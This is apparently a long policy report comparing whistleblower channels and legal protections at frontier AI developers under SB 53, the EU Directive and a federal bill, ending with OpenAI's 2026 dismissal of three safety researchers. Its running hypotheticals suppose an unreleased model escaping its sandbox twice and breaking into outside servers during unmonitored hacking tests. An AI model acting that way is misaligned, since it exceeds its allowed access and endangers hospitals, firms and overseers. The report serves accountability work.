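SB 53 guarantees this process only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They also need an employment contract under California law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A programmer who notices the gap in the monitoring while building an ordinary product might have no right to use the channel. The law also requires only that the process be "reasonable". It sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation, and does not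 require an independent investigator, an appeal or published statistics.

Illinois will require a similar anonymous process with monthly updates when SB 315 takes effect in January 2027. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists the two laws' provisions side by side.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more employers. Each member state has to write it into national law, and private companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and name an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, or of the end of the seven days if it sent none, the company must tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. Each country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

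The Directive protects only reports about breaches of certain EU laws. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. An engineer in Dublin might struggle to report the monitoring gap as a breach of the AI Act if the model was still a research prototype, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research prototypes.

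Suppose that difficulty does not arise, and that covered employees in San Francisco and Dublin both report the gap on Monday, March 1, 2027.

| Date in 2027 | EU Directive (Dublin) | SB 53 (San Francisco) |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company receives the report | The company receives the report |
| March 8 | Last day to acknowledge it | No deadline |
| April 1 | Nothing due | First monthly update |
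| May 1 and June 1 | Nothing due | Further updates while the case is open |
| June 8 | Last day to explain what the company has done or plans to do | Nothing due |
| June 30 | Nothing due | Latest date for officers and directors to see the report |

The Dublin deadline comes earlier if the company acknowledges the report promptly. If it does so on March 3, it has to give its explanation by June 3. The June 30 date for San Francisco assumes that the company had already briefed its directors in January or February, so it did not owe them another briefing until the second quarter. If it had not, it would have to show them the report by March 31.

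A company that followed the stricter rule at each point would have a decent procedure for ordinary cases. The reporter could stay anonymous and would hear from the company every month, an impartial person would follow up, and the company would have to explain itself by a set date. But the company could meet all these deadlines while the unmonitored tests continued. Neither law requires anyone to judge how urgent a report is, so companies have to add that step themselves.

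### OpenAI's two policies

In October 2024, after a public row over restrictive agreements with its staff, OpenAI became the first frontier AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Under that three-page version, employees could report to a manager, HR, the legal team or an anonymous Integrity Line. A concern about a business or policy decision went to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team that had made the decision. The policy offered feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis" (OpenAI, 2024).

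AIWI reviewed this policy with outside experts, including the academic who led the drafting of the international standard on whistleblowing systems. Its strongest objections were that the policy gives the legal team control over reports, lacks independent oversight and doesn't promise to keep the reporter informed.

OpenAI replaced the policy in January 2026 with a 13-page version. OpenAI's compliance team now coordinates the handling of reports. The policy makes "AI Safety Concerns" a separate category, with examples such as breaches of OpenAI's safety framework and gaps in testing. The team can escalate these concerns to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges that the revision at least partly meets eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer.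 OpenAI told AIWI that it started the revision before receiving the recommendations.

AIWI credits OpenAI with new deadlines of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update. These deadlines apply only to misconduct reports. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the reporter once the review is over, but sets no deadline for finishing it. The review is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation.

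The engineer's report could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an AI safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If Compliance classified the report as misconduct, OpenAI would aim to acknowledge it by March 3 and give an update by March 31. The policy sets no dates for safety concerns, though SB 53 or the Directive might still supply some. The classification depends on whether the manager broke the rule on purpose, which nobody can know before investigating. OpenAI could solve this by treating every alleged breach of the framework as possible misconduct until the facts are clear.

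The main text of OpenAI's 2026 policy also drops a sentence from 2024 that prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. OpenAI now explains that it cannot access the data that would reveal the reporter. That prevents tracing by software, but a manager could still guess who made the report. OpenAI could restore the ban without giving anything up.

AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy does not mention an appeal process or a separate route for reports about senior leaders. It also does not mention the monthly updates for employees who report concerns, or the quarterly briefings for directors, that SB 53 requires. OpenAI must follow the law regardless, and may already do so, but an employee who relies on the policy would not know to expect monthly updates. However, OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous line for safety concerns, while SB 53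 requires this only for covered employees.

### What the other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' policies on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The scores below are averages out of ten, based on evidence the institute collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
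| Google DeepMind | No separate policy; Google's code of conduct describes the channels | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The full 13-page policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A summary in its code of conduct, and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement that staff may warn government agencies about imminent threats | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Yearly statistics on whistleblowing | Not rated |

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI no points for letting investigators correspond with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy describes this. It gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for reports about executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. The scores also measure promises, so a company could score well even if everyone were too afraid to use its channel.

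Anthropic first published its policy in December 2025. According to AIWI, reports at that time went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive accountable for the framework, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. In February 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is sensible, because an unsure employee can ask without accusing anyone. The Future of Life Institute still found no separate route for reports about senior executives and no deadlines for acknowledging reports or giving feedback. A broader policy on breaches of the law and other company rules remains internal.

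Meta told the institute that it was preparing a procedure for employees to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework, anonymously if they wished. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer presumably wants Meta's models to succeed and may have approved the work in question, so Meta should also send the reports to a board member.

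In an earlier survey, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it keeps its whistleblowing policy private because the policy applies only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies mostly to its own employees and OpenAI published it. The procedures in a whistleblowing policy are also of little use to a competitor. Yet Transformer reports that one AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have these policies published.

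None of the nine rated companies scored any points for measuring how well its channel works. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and to commission internal and external reviews, and AIWI considers it the first frontier developer to do so. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that already publish yearly figures, so size and commercial secrecy are weak reasons for not publishing them.

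### What insiders say

AIWI interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers for its 2025 campaign and concluded that many did not know, understand or trust their company's channel. One interviewee said they knew little about the procedure and felt uncomfortable asking about it. Another expected subtle consequences for reporting, rather than dismissal.

An Anthropic employee gave a more positive account in an online discussion. They wrote that they would simply post a concern about the safety framework in a suitable Slack channel, and that this happened occasionally. They also considered the formal reporting line a real option.

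These are the views of three people at companies that employ thousands. AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, and it was campaigning for more openness at the time. Employees who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may also trust their employers less than their colleagues do. The remarks help identify possible faults, such as staff being afraid to ask how the channel works, but not how common those faults are.

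A company could easily get better evidence from an anonymous staff survey. The Future of Life Institute suggests one with a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. An outside inspector could run the survey and also ask staff where they would send a report. If many didn't know, the company could quickly fix that.

### The nuclear regulator's way of handling dissent

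The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for staff who disagree with a technical decision. An employee first tries to settle the matter with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee files a "differing professional opinion", a written statement of the decision, the objection and what could go wrong. A senior manager appoints a small panel of experts who were not involved in the decision, including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel advises the manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the head of the commission's staff or, in some cases, to the commission's chairman.

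Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2013. He argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant was operating outside the terms of its licence. A review panel disagreed, and the commission rejected his appeal in September 2014. It also published the documents, so outsiders could read both sides.

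This design suits disputes at AI developers in which nobody has misbehaved. Two competent people can disagree about whether a monitor is good enough, and an ordinary misconduct investigation cannot settle that. OpenAI's review of safety concerns handles the same kind of dispute but has no panel, no expert of the reporter's choosing and no stated appeal. A developer could add all three without a law requiring it.

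A developer would need to adapt this process. Peck's case took more than a year, during which the plant kept running, and a developer might release three or four major models in that time. A developer's panel should therefore report within a week or two, and the disputed work should pause until then if the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse. The dissenter also argues the case openly, which takes courage at a company that can dismiss people at will. Someone from the compliance team could present an anonymous colleague's argument instead, though less convincingly. The panel should include an outsider because the developer's employees may own shares whose value depends on the panel's decision.

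### Confidential reports in aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. People were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, so NASA receives the reports as a neutral body.

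The reporter gives their name, and analysts may call to ask for details. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and removes names from the account before adding it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the organisations that can fix it. NASA does not give this confidentiality to reports of accidents and crimes.

Reporters also benefit directly, because the FAA will normally waive the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, provided the person has a clean recent record and the event was not an accident or a crime. The system has received more than two million reports.

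A similar scheme could help AI developers learn from near misses. In the spring of 2026, for instance, a warning that test environments might have an open internet connection could have prompted several companies to check theirs. A company's own channel cannot spread such a warning, since few companies want to tell competitors about their mistakes.

NASA's scheme fits AI less well in other respects. Removing names protects pilots because there are so many flights, but there are only a few frontier developers, so an account of an unusual test could reveal the company and the team. The people running an AI scheme would often have to publish a general warning instead of the account itself. No regulator can offer AI staff a waiver like the FAA's, because the penalty staff fear usually comes from their employer. NASA also collects reports to find patterns, without investigating each one or telling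 the reporter who was right. The engineer with the unmonitored tests needs someone to stop the tests, so a confidential scheme could only supplement the company's own channel.

### Complaints from outsiders

Employees are not the only people who may need to complain. If the unmonitored model broke into a small firm's servers, the firm would want to know what the model had copied, and perhaps want compensation. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out eight criteria for a company's grievance mechanism:

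- **Legitimate:** the people it serves trust it, and someone is accountable for its fairness.
- **Accessible:** they know about it and get help if they have trouble using it.
- **Predictable:** the procedure is clear and has a timetable.
- **Equitable:** complainants can get the information and advice they need to take part on fair terms.
- **Transparent:** the company keeps complainants informed and tells the public how the mechanism performs.
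- **Rights-compatible:** the outcomes respect internationally recognised human rights.
- **A source of learning:** the company uses complaints to prevent further harm.
- **Based on dialogue:** the company consults the people it serves and tries to reach agreed solutions.

Most of the channels AI developers offer outsiders are for reporting faults. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for security flaws, bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) and an email address for safety problems. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* invites reports of ways to misuse the company's models that would not count as ordinary security flaws. These channels are fairly accessible and fairly good at helping developers learn from reports. But they serve people who want to help the company or earn a reward, and a victim who wants a remedy needs a different procedure.

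People cannot use a complaint form if they do not know that they have a complaint or whom it is against, as is the case for some victims of the 2026 breaches. A developer that finds such a breach should therefore contact the victims itself, share the relevant logs and explain how to seek compensation.

The eight criteria are broad enough that almost any company could claim to meet them. They contain no deadlines, for example, so a developer would have to set its own. Their most demanding implication for an AI developer is that an independent third party should decide a complaint if the developer and the victim cannot agree. Hugging Face has security experts who could dispute OpenAI's account of the attack, but a smaller victim might need the developer to pay for an independent adviser.

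## Protecting people who report, inside and outside the company

Most private employees in the United States work at will, so those who report a danger need a law that forbids punishing them for that kind of report. Most whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and an AI developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

### The same report under different laws

Suppose a software engineer at a large developer in San Francisco learns from a test log that an unreleased model has twice escaped its sandbox. The company plans to run a harder hacking test in the same sandbox next week. The engineer fears that the model could get into a hospital's computers and that a few patients could die. No law forbids the test, and the company's safety framework contains no promise about sandboxes. When the engineer's manager refuses to postpone the test, the engineer writes to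 California's attorney general. The company finds out and fires the engineer.

| Law | Would it protect the engineer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probably not | It protects reports of lawbreaking |
| SB 53 (California) | No | The engineer does not work on safety, and the danger is too small to count as catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Probably, if the engineer worked in New York | It also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public |
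| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably, if the engineer worked in Illinois | It has a similar standard |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | No | It covers only employees of the federal government |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Unclear, even if the engineer worked in the EU | The report must concern a breach of EU law, and the AI Act may not apply to an unreleased model |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Probably, if Congress passed it | It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger |

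In California, an engineer who reported unmonitored hacking tests would have much stronger legal protection if the company's framework had promised to monitor all such tests. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53, so section 1102.5 would protect the report. Two people who report the same danger can therefore have different rights because their employers worded their frameworks differently.

This gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned of a similar effect when California's expert panel seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only if they involved a breach of company policy. They pointed out that protection under existing laws depends on how serious and likely the danger is. Federal railway law, for example, protects a worker who reports a hazardous condition in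 good faith. The New York and Illinois laws apply to every industry, so an AI developer with an office in either state must already comply with the broader standard.

### What California protects

Section 1102.5 is the most important protection for most frontier AI staff, because most of them work in California. It covers public- and private-sector employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking a law or regulation. They can tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, and they can testify before a public body holding an inquiry.

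SB 53 extended this protection indirectly by making more conduct illegal. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee can now report that a developer has published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report a critical safety incident, or violated its framework. A lawyer for the engineer with the leaky sandbox would look for such a violation. The engineer might have a case if, for instance, the company had publicly exaggerated how well it contains dangerous models.

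SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from "covered employees", whose work must involve the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who qualifies. A critical safety incident can include the theft of model weights, so a court could decide that the term covers everyone who works on information security, or it could limit the term to the few people who study catastrophic risks. Before reporting, an employee would have to guess whether the law protects them.

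The danger must also count as catastrophic under SB 53. Because the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident, a model that endangered hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify. A cyberattack that a person directed would not qualify either, however large, because the act covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which could matter to staff who work on military contracts.

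Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and company officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Legislature's analysis of the September 2, 2025 version describes protection for employees in general. The newspaper reports that by September 5, amendments had restricted protection to covered employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that developers had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

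The critics are right that the amendments excluded most of the workforce. But the Public Press goes too far in listing SB 53, in its comparison of laws, as offering no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee can report a foreseeable catastrophe before it hurts anyone. The final act also improves in some respects on an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and whose ban on company policies that silence staff did not mention contracts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains.

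### Winning a case

A covered employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The standard needs to be this demanding because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the judge to consider whether the alleged retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in effect if the company appeals.

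The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000. Even the smallest developer that SB 53 counts as "large" takes in that much revenue about every ten minutes, and the maximum fine for violating the framework is a hundred times higher. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger deterrent because the employee can recover losses and legal fees, but the employee has to take on a very rich company just after losing their salary.

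SB 53 lets covered employees report a good-faith concern through a company's anonymous channel, but protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore report anonymously, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The act also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made a report. Legislators could easily fix both problems.

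### What Europe protects

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom a company might punish in the whistleblower's place. Protecting relatives would be useful in San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. If an employer penalizes someone after they report, it has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

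Reports under the Directive still have to concern EU law, but the Directive defines "breach" broadly. The definition includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, and breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from loss of control. Failing to deal with a danger can therefore be a breach in the EU even when it would be legal in California.

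The main weakness in protection for people who report is still the AI Act's exclusion of research prototypes. An engineer in Dublin could argue that the Act applies because the company was preparing the model for the European market or had already released a version of it, but nobody should have to win that argument before warning a regulator about a risk involving a hospital.

### The federal bill

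Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (who runs AIWI) consider it the strongest proposal so far, mainly because an employee could report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security without identifying a broken law.

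The bill would protect current and former employees who reported such a danger, a violation of federal law, or a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The engineer in San Francisco would still have to choose the right recipient, since a state attorney general is not a federal official.

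The bill has broad support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). By early December, there was no public report that it had passed.

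In June 2026, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That looked like a better route because Congress almost always passes the bill, but the Senate voted in July against starting debate on it and still had not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators could still add the protections to a final version in December.

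Otherwise the whistleblower bill will lapse in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to start again in the new Congress. Their chances there may be good, because half of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, who will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes the incoming majority as eager to investigate technology companies.

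A wider federal AI law could also affect state protections for employees who report. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, contained whistleblower protections but would have displaced state laws on frontier safety. Its sponsors later split it up, and none of the 11 bills that came out of a House committee had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The related FRONTIER Act now looks less threatening to state law. Under an outline that one of its sponsors published on November 19, states could generally keep laws at least as protective as the federal one (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

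### How contracts keep people quiet

A company can discourage reports without dismissing anyone by having employees sign agreements that restrict what they can say. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal inside information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize the company, sometimes for life, even when the criticism rests on public facts. Courts may refuse to enforce these agreements against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure of this and may not want to pay a lawyer to find out.

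OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though his equity was worth nearly $2 million. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and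 an independent expert body. They also asked companies to protect employees who went public after other routes had failed, provided they did not reveal trade secrets unnecessarily.

The signatories have since got part of what they asked for. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Several developers have also published reporting policies. But most employees still cannot safely report a serious danger that is lawful and falls short of a catastrophe, and American private-sector staff have no general right to go public. OpenAI changed its terms because of bad publicity, and a less famous company might not have.

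Equity remains a powerful reason to stay quiet. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57%, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, is equity. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell except in sales that the company organises, so the company could hurt a former employee by excluding them from those sales.

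Courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity, but Ganz and Koch want the law to guarantee it, which SB 53 does not do. One of the law's clauses says that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. This is probably meant to keep a drop in a company's share price from counting towards the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, though the Public Press reads it as limiting what a whistleblower can recover.

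Many AI researchers in the United States depend on their employer for a visa. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common type for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Even a strong retaliation case will take longer than that. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their report.

Arbitration clauses require an employee to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually in confidence. Even if the employee wins, colleagues and regulators may never learn about the case. California cannot easily ban these clauses because federal arbitration law overrides most state attempts to do so. Congress can ban them, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from making employees agree to arbitration before a dispute arises.

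### Taking a concern outside

The safest outside route depends on where the employee works and whether the danger breaks a law.

| Route | What it offers | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | A hotline | Any employee who reports lawbreaking; covered employees who report a catastrophic danger |
| New York's attorney general | A confidential online portal | People who work in New York, including for reports of a substantial danger |
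| The EU's AI Office | An anonymous reporting tool with a secure inbox | People in the EU who report breaches of the AI Act |
| Congress | Publicity, hearings and, through committees, subpoenas | Uncertain for private employees |
| The press | Publicity | No specific protection for most private employees in the US; conditional protection in the EU |
| An independent lawyer | Confidential advice before making a report | Legal privilege, plus some immunity for sharing trade secrets |

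California's attorney general can pass whistleblowers' reports to other officials, and must send legislators an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. However, SB 53 does not require the attorney general to accept anonymous reports or keep names confidential. The Institute for Law & AI says the attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. A covered employee could therefore be fully protected when reporting a lawful but catastrophic danger, and the attorney general might still not act on the report.

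New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her portal, according to Mondaq. Her office can already act under data-security and computer-hacking laws, and will be able to enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027. New York's labour law generally requires employees to try to tell their employer before they go to the authorities unless, for example, they reasonably believe there is an imminent and serious danger to the public. An employee in San Francisco can use the portal too, but would have to rely on California's narrower protections if the company retaliated.

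The AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models. They can report in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Before August 2026, the tool offered its users confidentiality, but the Directive did not yet protect them. People who work in California can also send a report, but they should not count on legal protection, because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include foreign regulators.

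Members of Congress can draw attention to a case quickly. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked its chief executive to protect whistleblowers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). But private-sector employees who contact a member of Congress take a legal risk. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", a term it does not define, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that this may not include members of Congress. Testifying at a hearing about lawbreaking is probably safer, because section 1102.5 covers testimony to public bodies conducting an inquiry.

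Going to the press is the riskiest route. A journalist can promise not to name a source, but the company may still work out who it was. EU law protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or are unlikely to deal with the problem, if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation, or if the public is in imminent danger. Ganz and Koch advise against asking American legislators for a similar rule because they consider it unprecedented in the US.

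Legal protection for disclosures to the press would be new for most private employees, but federal employees have had some for years. In 2003, the air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain long flights during a hijacking alert. The government dismissed him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not exclude his disclosure from whistleblower protection. An AI law could start with a narrow version of that right, covering disclosures about an imminent danger that the authorities have ignored.

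An employee considering any of these routes should usually talk to an independent lawyer first. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who take AI cases, some without charge, and offers grants for legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask an outside expert a question without revealing confidential information. That could help someone who is unsure whether a test result is alarming or normal.

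### Secrets, security and mistakes

Companies have a fair concern about trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire an employee, learn how the model worked and claim the disclosure was whistleblowing. Since 2016, US law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets confidentially to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer with the leaky sandbox might therefore have no immunity for describing it to the attorney general, since the company had broken no law.

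A law could extend that immunity to people who report serious dangers, but only if they report to a designated government office. Bullock and Arnold recommend an office or hotline with secure procedures for receiving and acting on AI reports. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks, and employees would know where to report. The office would need technical staff who could tell a dangerous result from an ordinary one, and an attorney general's office may not have them.

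Restricting protection to covered employees does less to keep secrets safe than its supporters suggest. The safety staff who clearly qualify already see some of the company's most sensitive material, including test results that a terrorist or a rival might want. The law leaves out thousands of other people, many of whom have fewer secrets to reveal. Controlling where a report goes and how officials handle it would make more sense.

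Some information is dangerous to publish even when a company has behaved badly. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could teach someone else to do the same. This risk is a strong argument for reporting first through a secure government channel and leaving such details out of any public disclosure. It is a weaker argument against protecting whistleblowers, because they can also reveal threats to national security, such as poor protection of model weights from foreign spies. An employee who works with classified information needs to report to an official cleared to receive it, such as the inspector general of the relevant agency, rather than through New York's portal.

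Employees will also make mistakes. They may see only part of the evidence, or misread a test that was supposed to fail. SB 53 requires only that they have reasonable cause to believe in the danger, and they can turn out to be wrong. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower under the law needs "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the requirement, but she is right that the threshold is a problem, because an engineer may have good evidence that a model could kill people and no sensible way to judge whether it would kill 40 or 60.

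A mistaken report to a regulator takes up some of the company's time and perhaps leads to some legal fees. A mistaken story in the press can do much more damage, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before protecting a public disclosure. The reasonable-belief standard excludes people who knowingly make things up, but not an employee who expects to lose their job and reports a genuine problem partly to make dismissal harder. Ganz and Koch think motive should not matter. They are right about the report itself, because a leak in a sandbox is just as serious when a resentful employee finds it.

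### Contractors and embedded assessors

AI developers use many outsiders for safety work, but California's laws protect hardly any of them because Section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover only employees. A contractor who worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that they were an employee, but someone at a firm such as Irregular probably could not. If Irregular's staff warned the authorities about a client's tests, the client could end the contract without violating SB 53's ban on retaliation.

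The federal bill might protect contractors. The Legal 500 lists them among the people the bill would protect, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that protection to the version in the defence bill. The final wording should make clear whether contractors are covered.

Embedded assessors are in a similar position. METR employs its assessors, so California law can protect them from METR but gives them little protection from Anthropic. Anthropic could not dismiss them, but it could withdraw their access or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. For a small non-profit, either could be as serious as dismissal is for an individual. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluators even when they help with a government investigation.

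SB 53 does not protect employees who report a danger to an independent assessor such as METR. It covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. An Anthropic employee who told METR about a catastrophic danger would therefore depend on Anthropic's permission to speak. California could close this gap by adding independent assessors to the list of protected recipients.

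A company may argue that a tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing their job, and so was not a whistleblower. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech", and some American laws do not clearly protect them. Section 1102.5 explicitly protects duty speech about lawbreaking. SB 53's section on catastrophic dangers does not mention it, although nearly everyone that section covers reports risks as part of their job.

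Ganz and Koch recommend protecting contractors, assessors and the organisations they work for, as well as anyone who helps a whistleblower. They suggest writing "persons" instead of "individuals" in the law so that it covers organisations such as METR. Developers can already promise in their contracts not to withdraw an assessor's access or sue over a report to the authorities. Unlike a statute, that promise would last only as long as the contract.

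## Telling discipline from retaliation: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around October 1, 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for speaking out and for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right, but they can work out what a court or an independent reviewer would need to know.

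### Who the three were

Tomek Korbak studied monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. He was also METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on the same investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Almost 1,400 people, including 394 OpenAI employees, signed a petition for pacing.

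None of the three had hidden their views. According to thezvi, Korbak posted shortly before the dismissals that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### What each side says

OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed the White House pledge to work with outside evaluators (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, citing sources who said OpenAI had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

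Each of the three describes a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and its IT staff did not remove the access when she asked. She says that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

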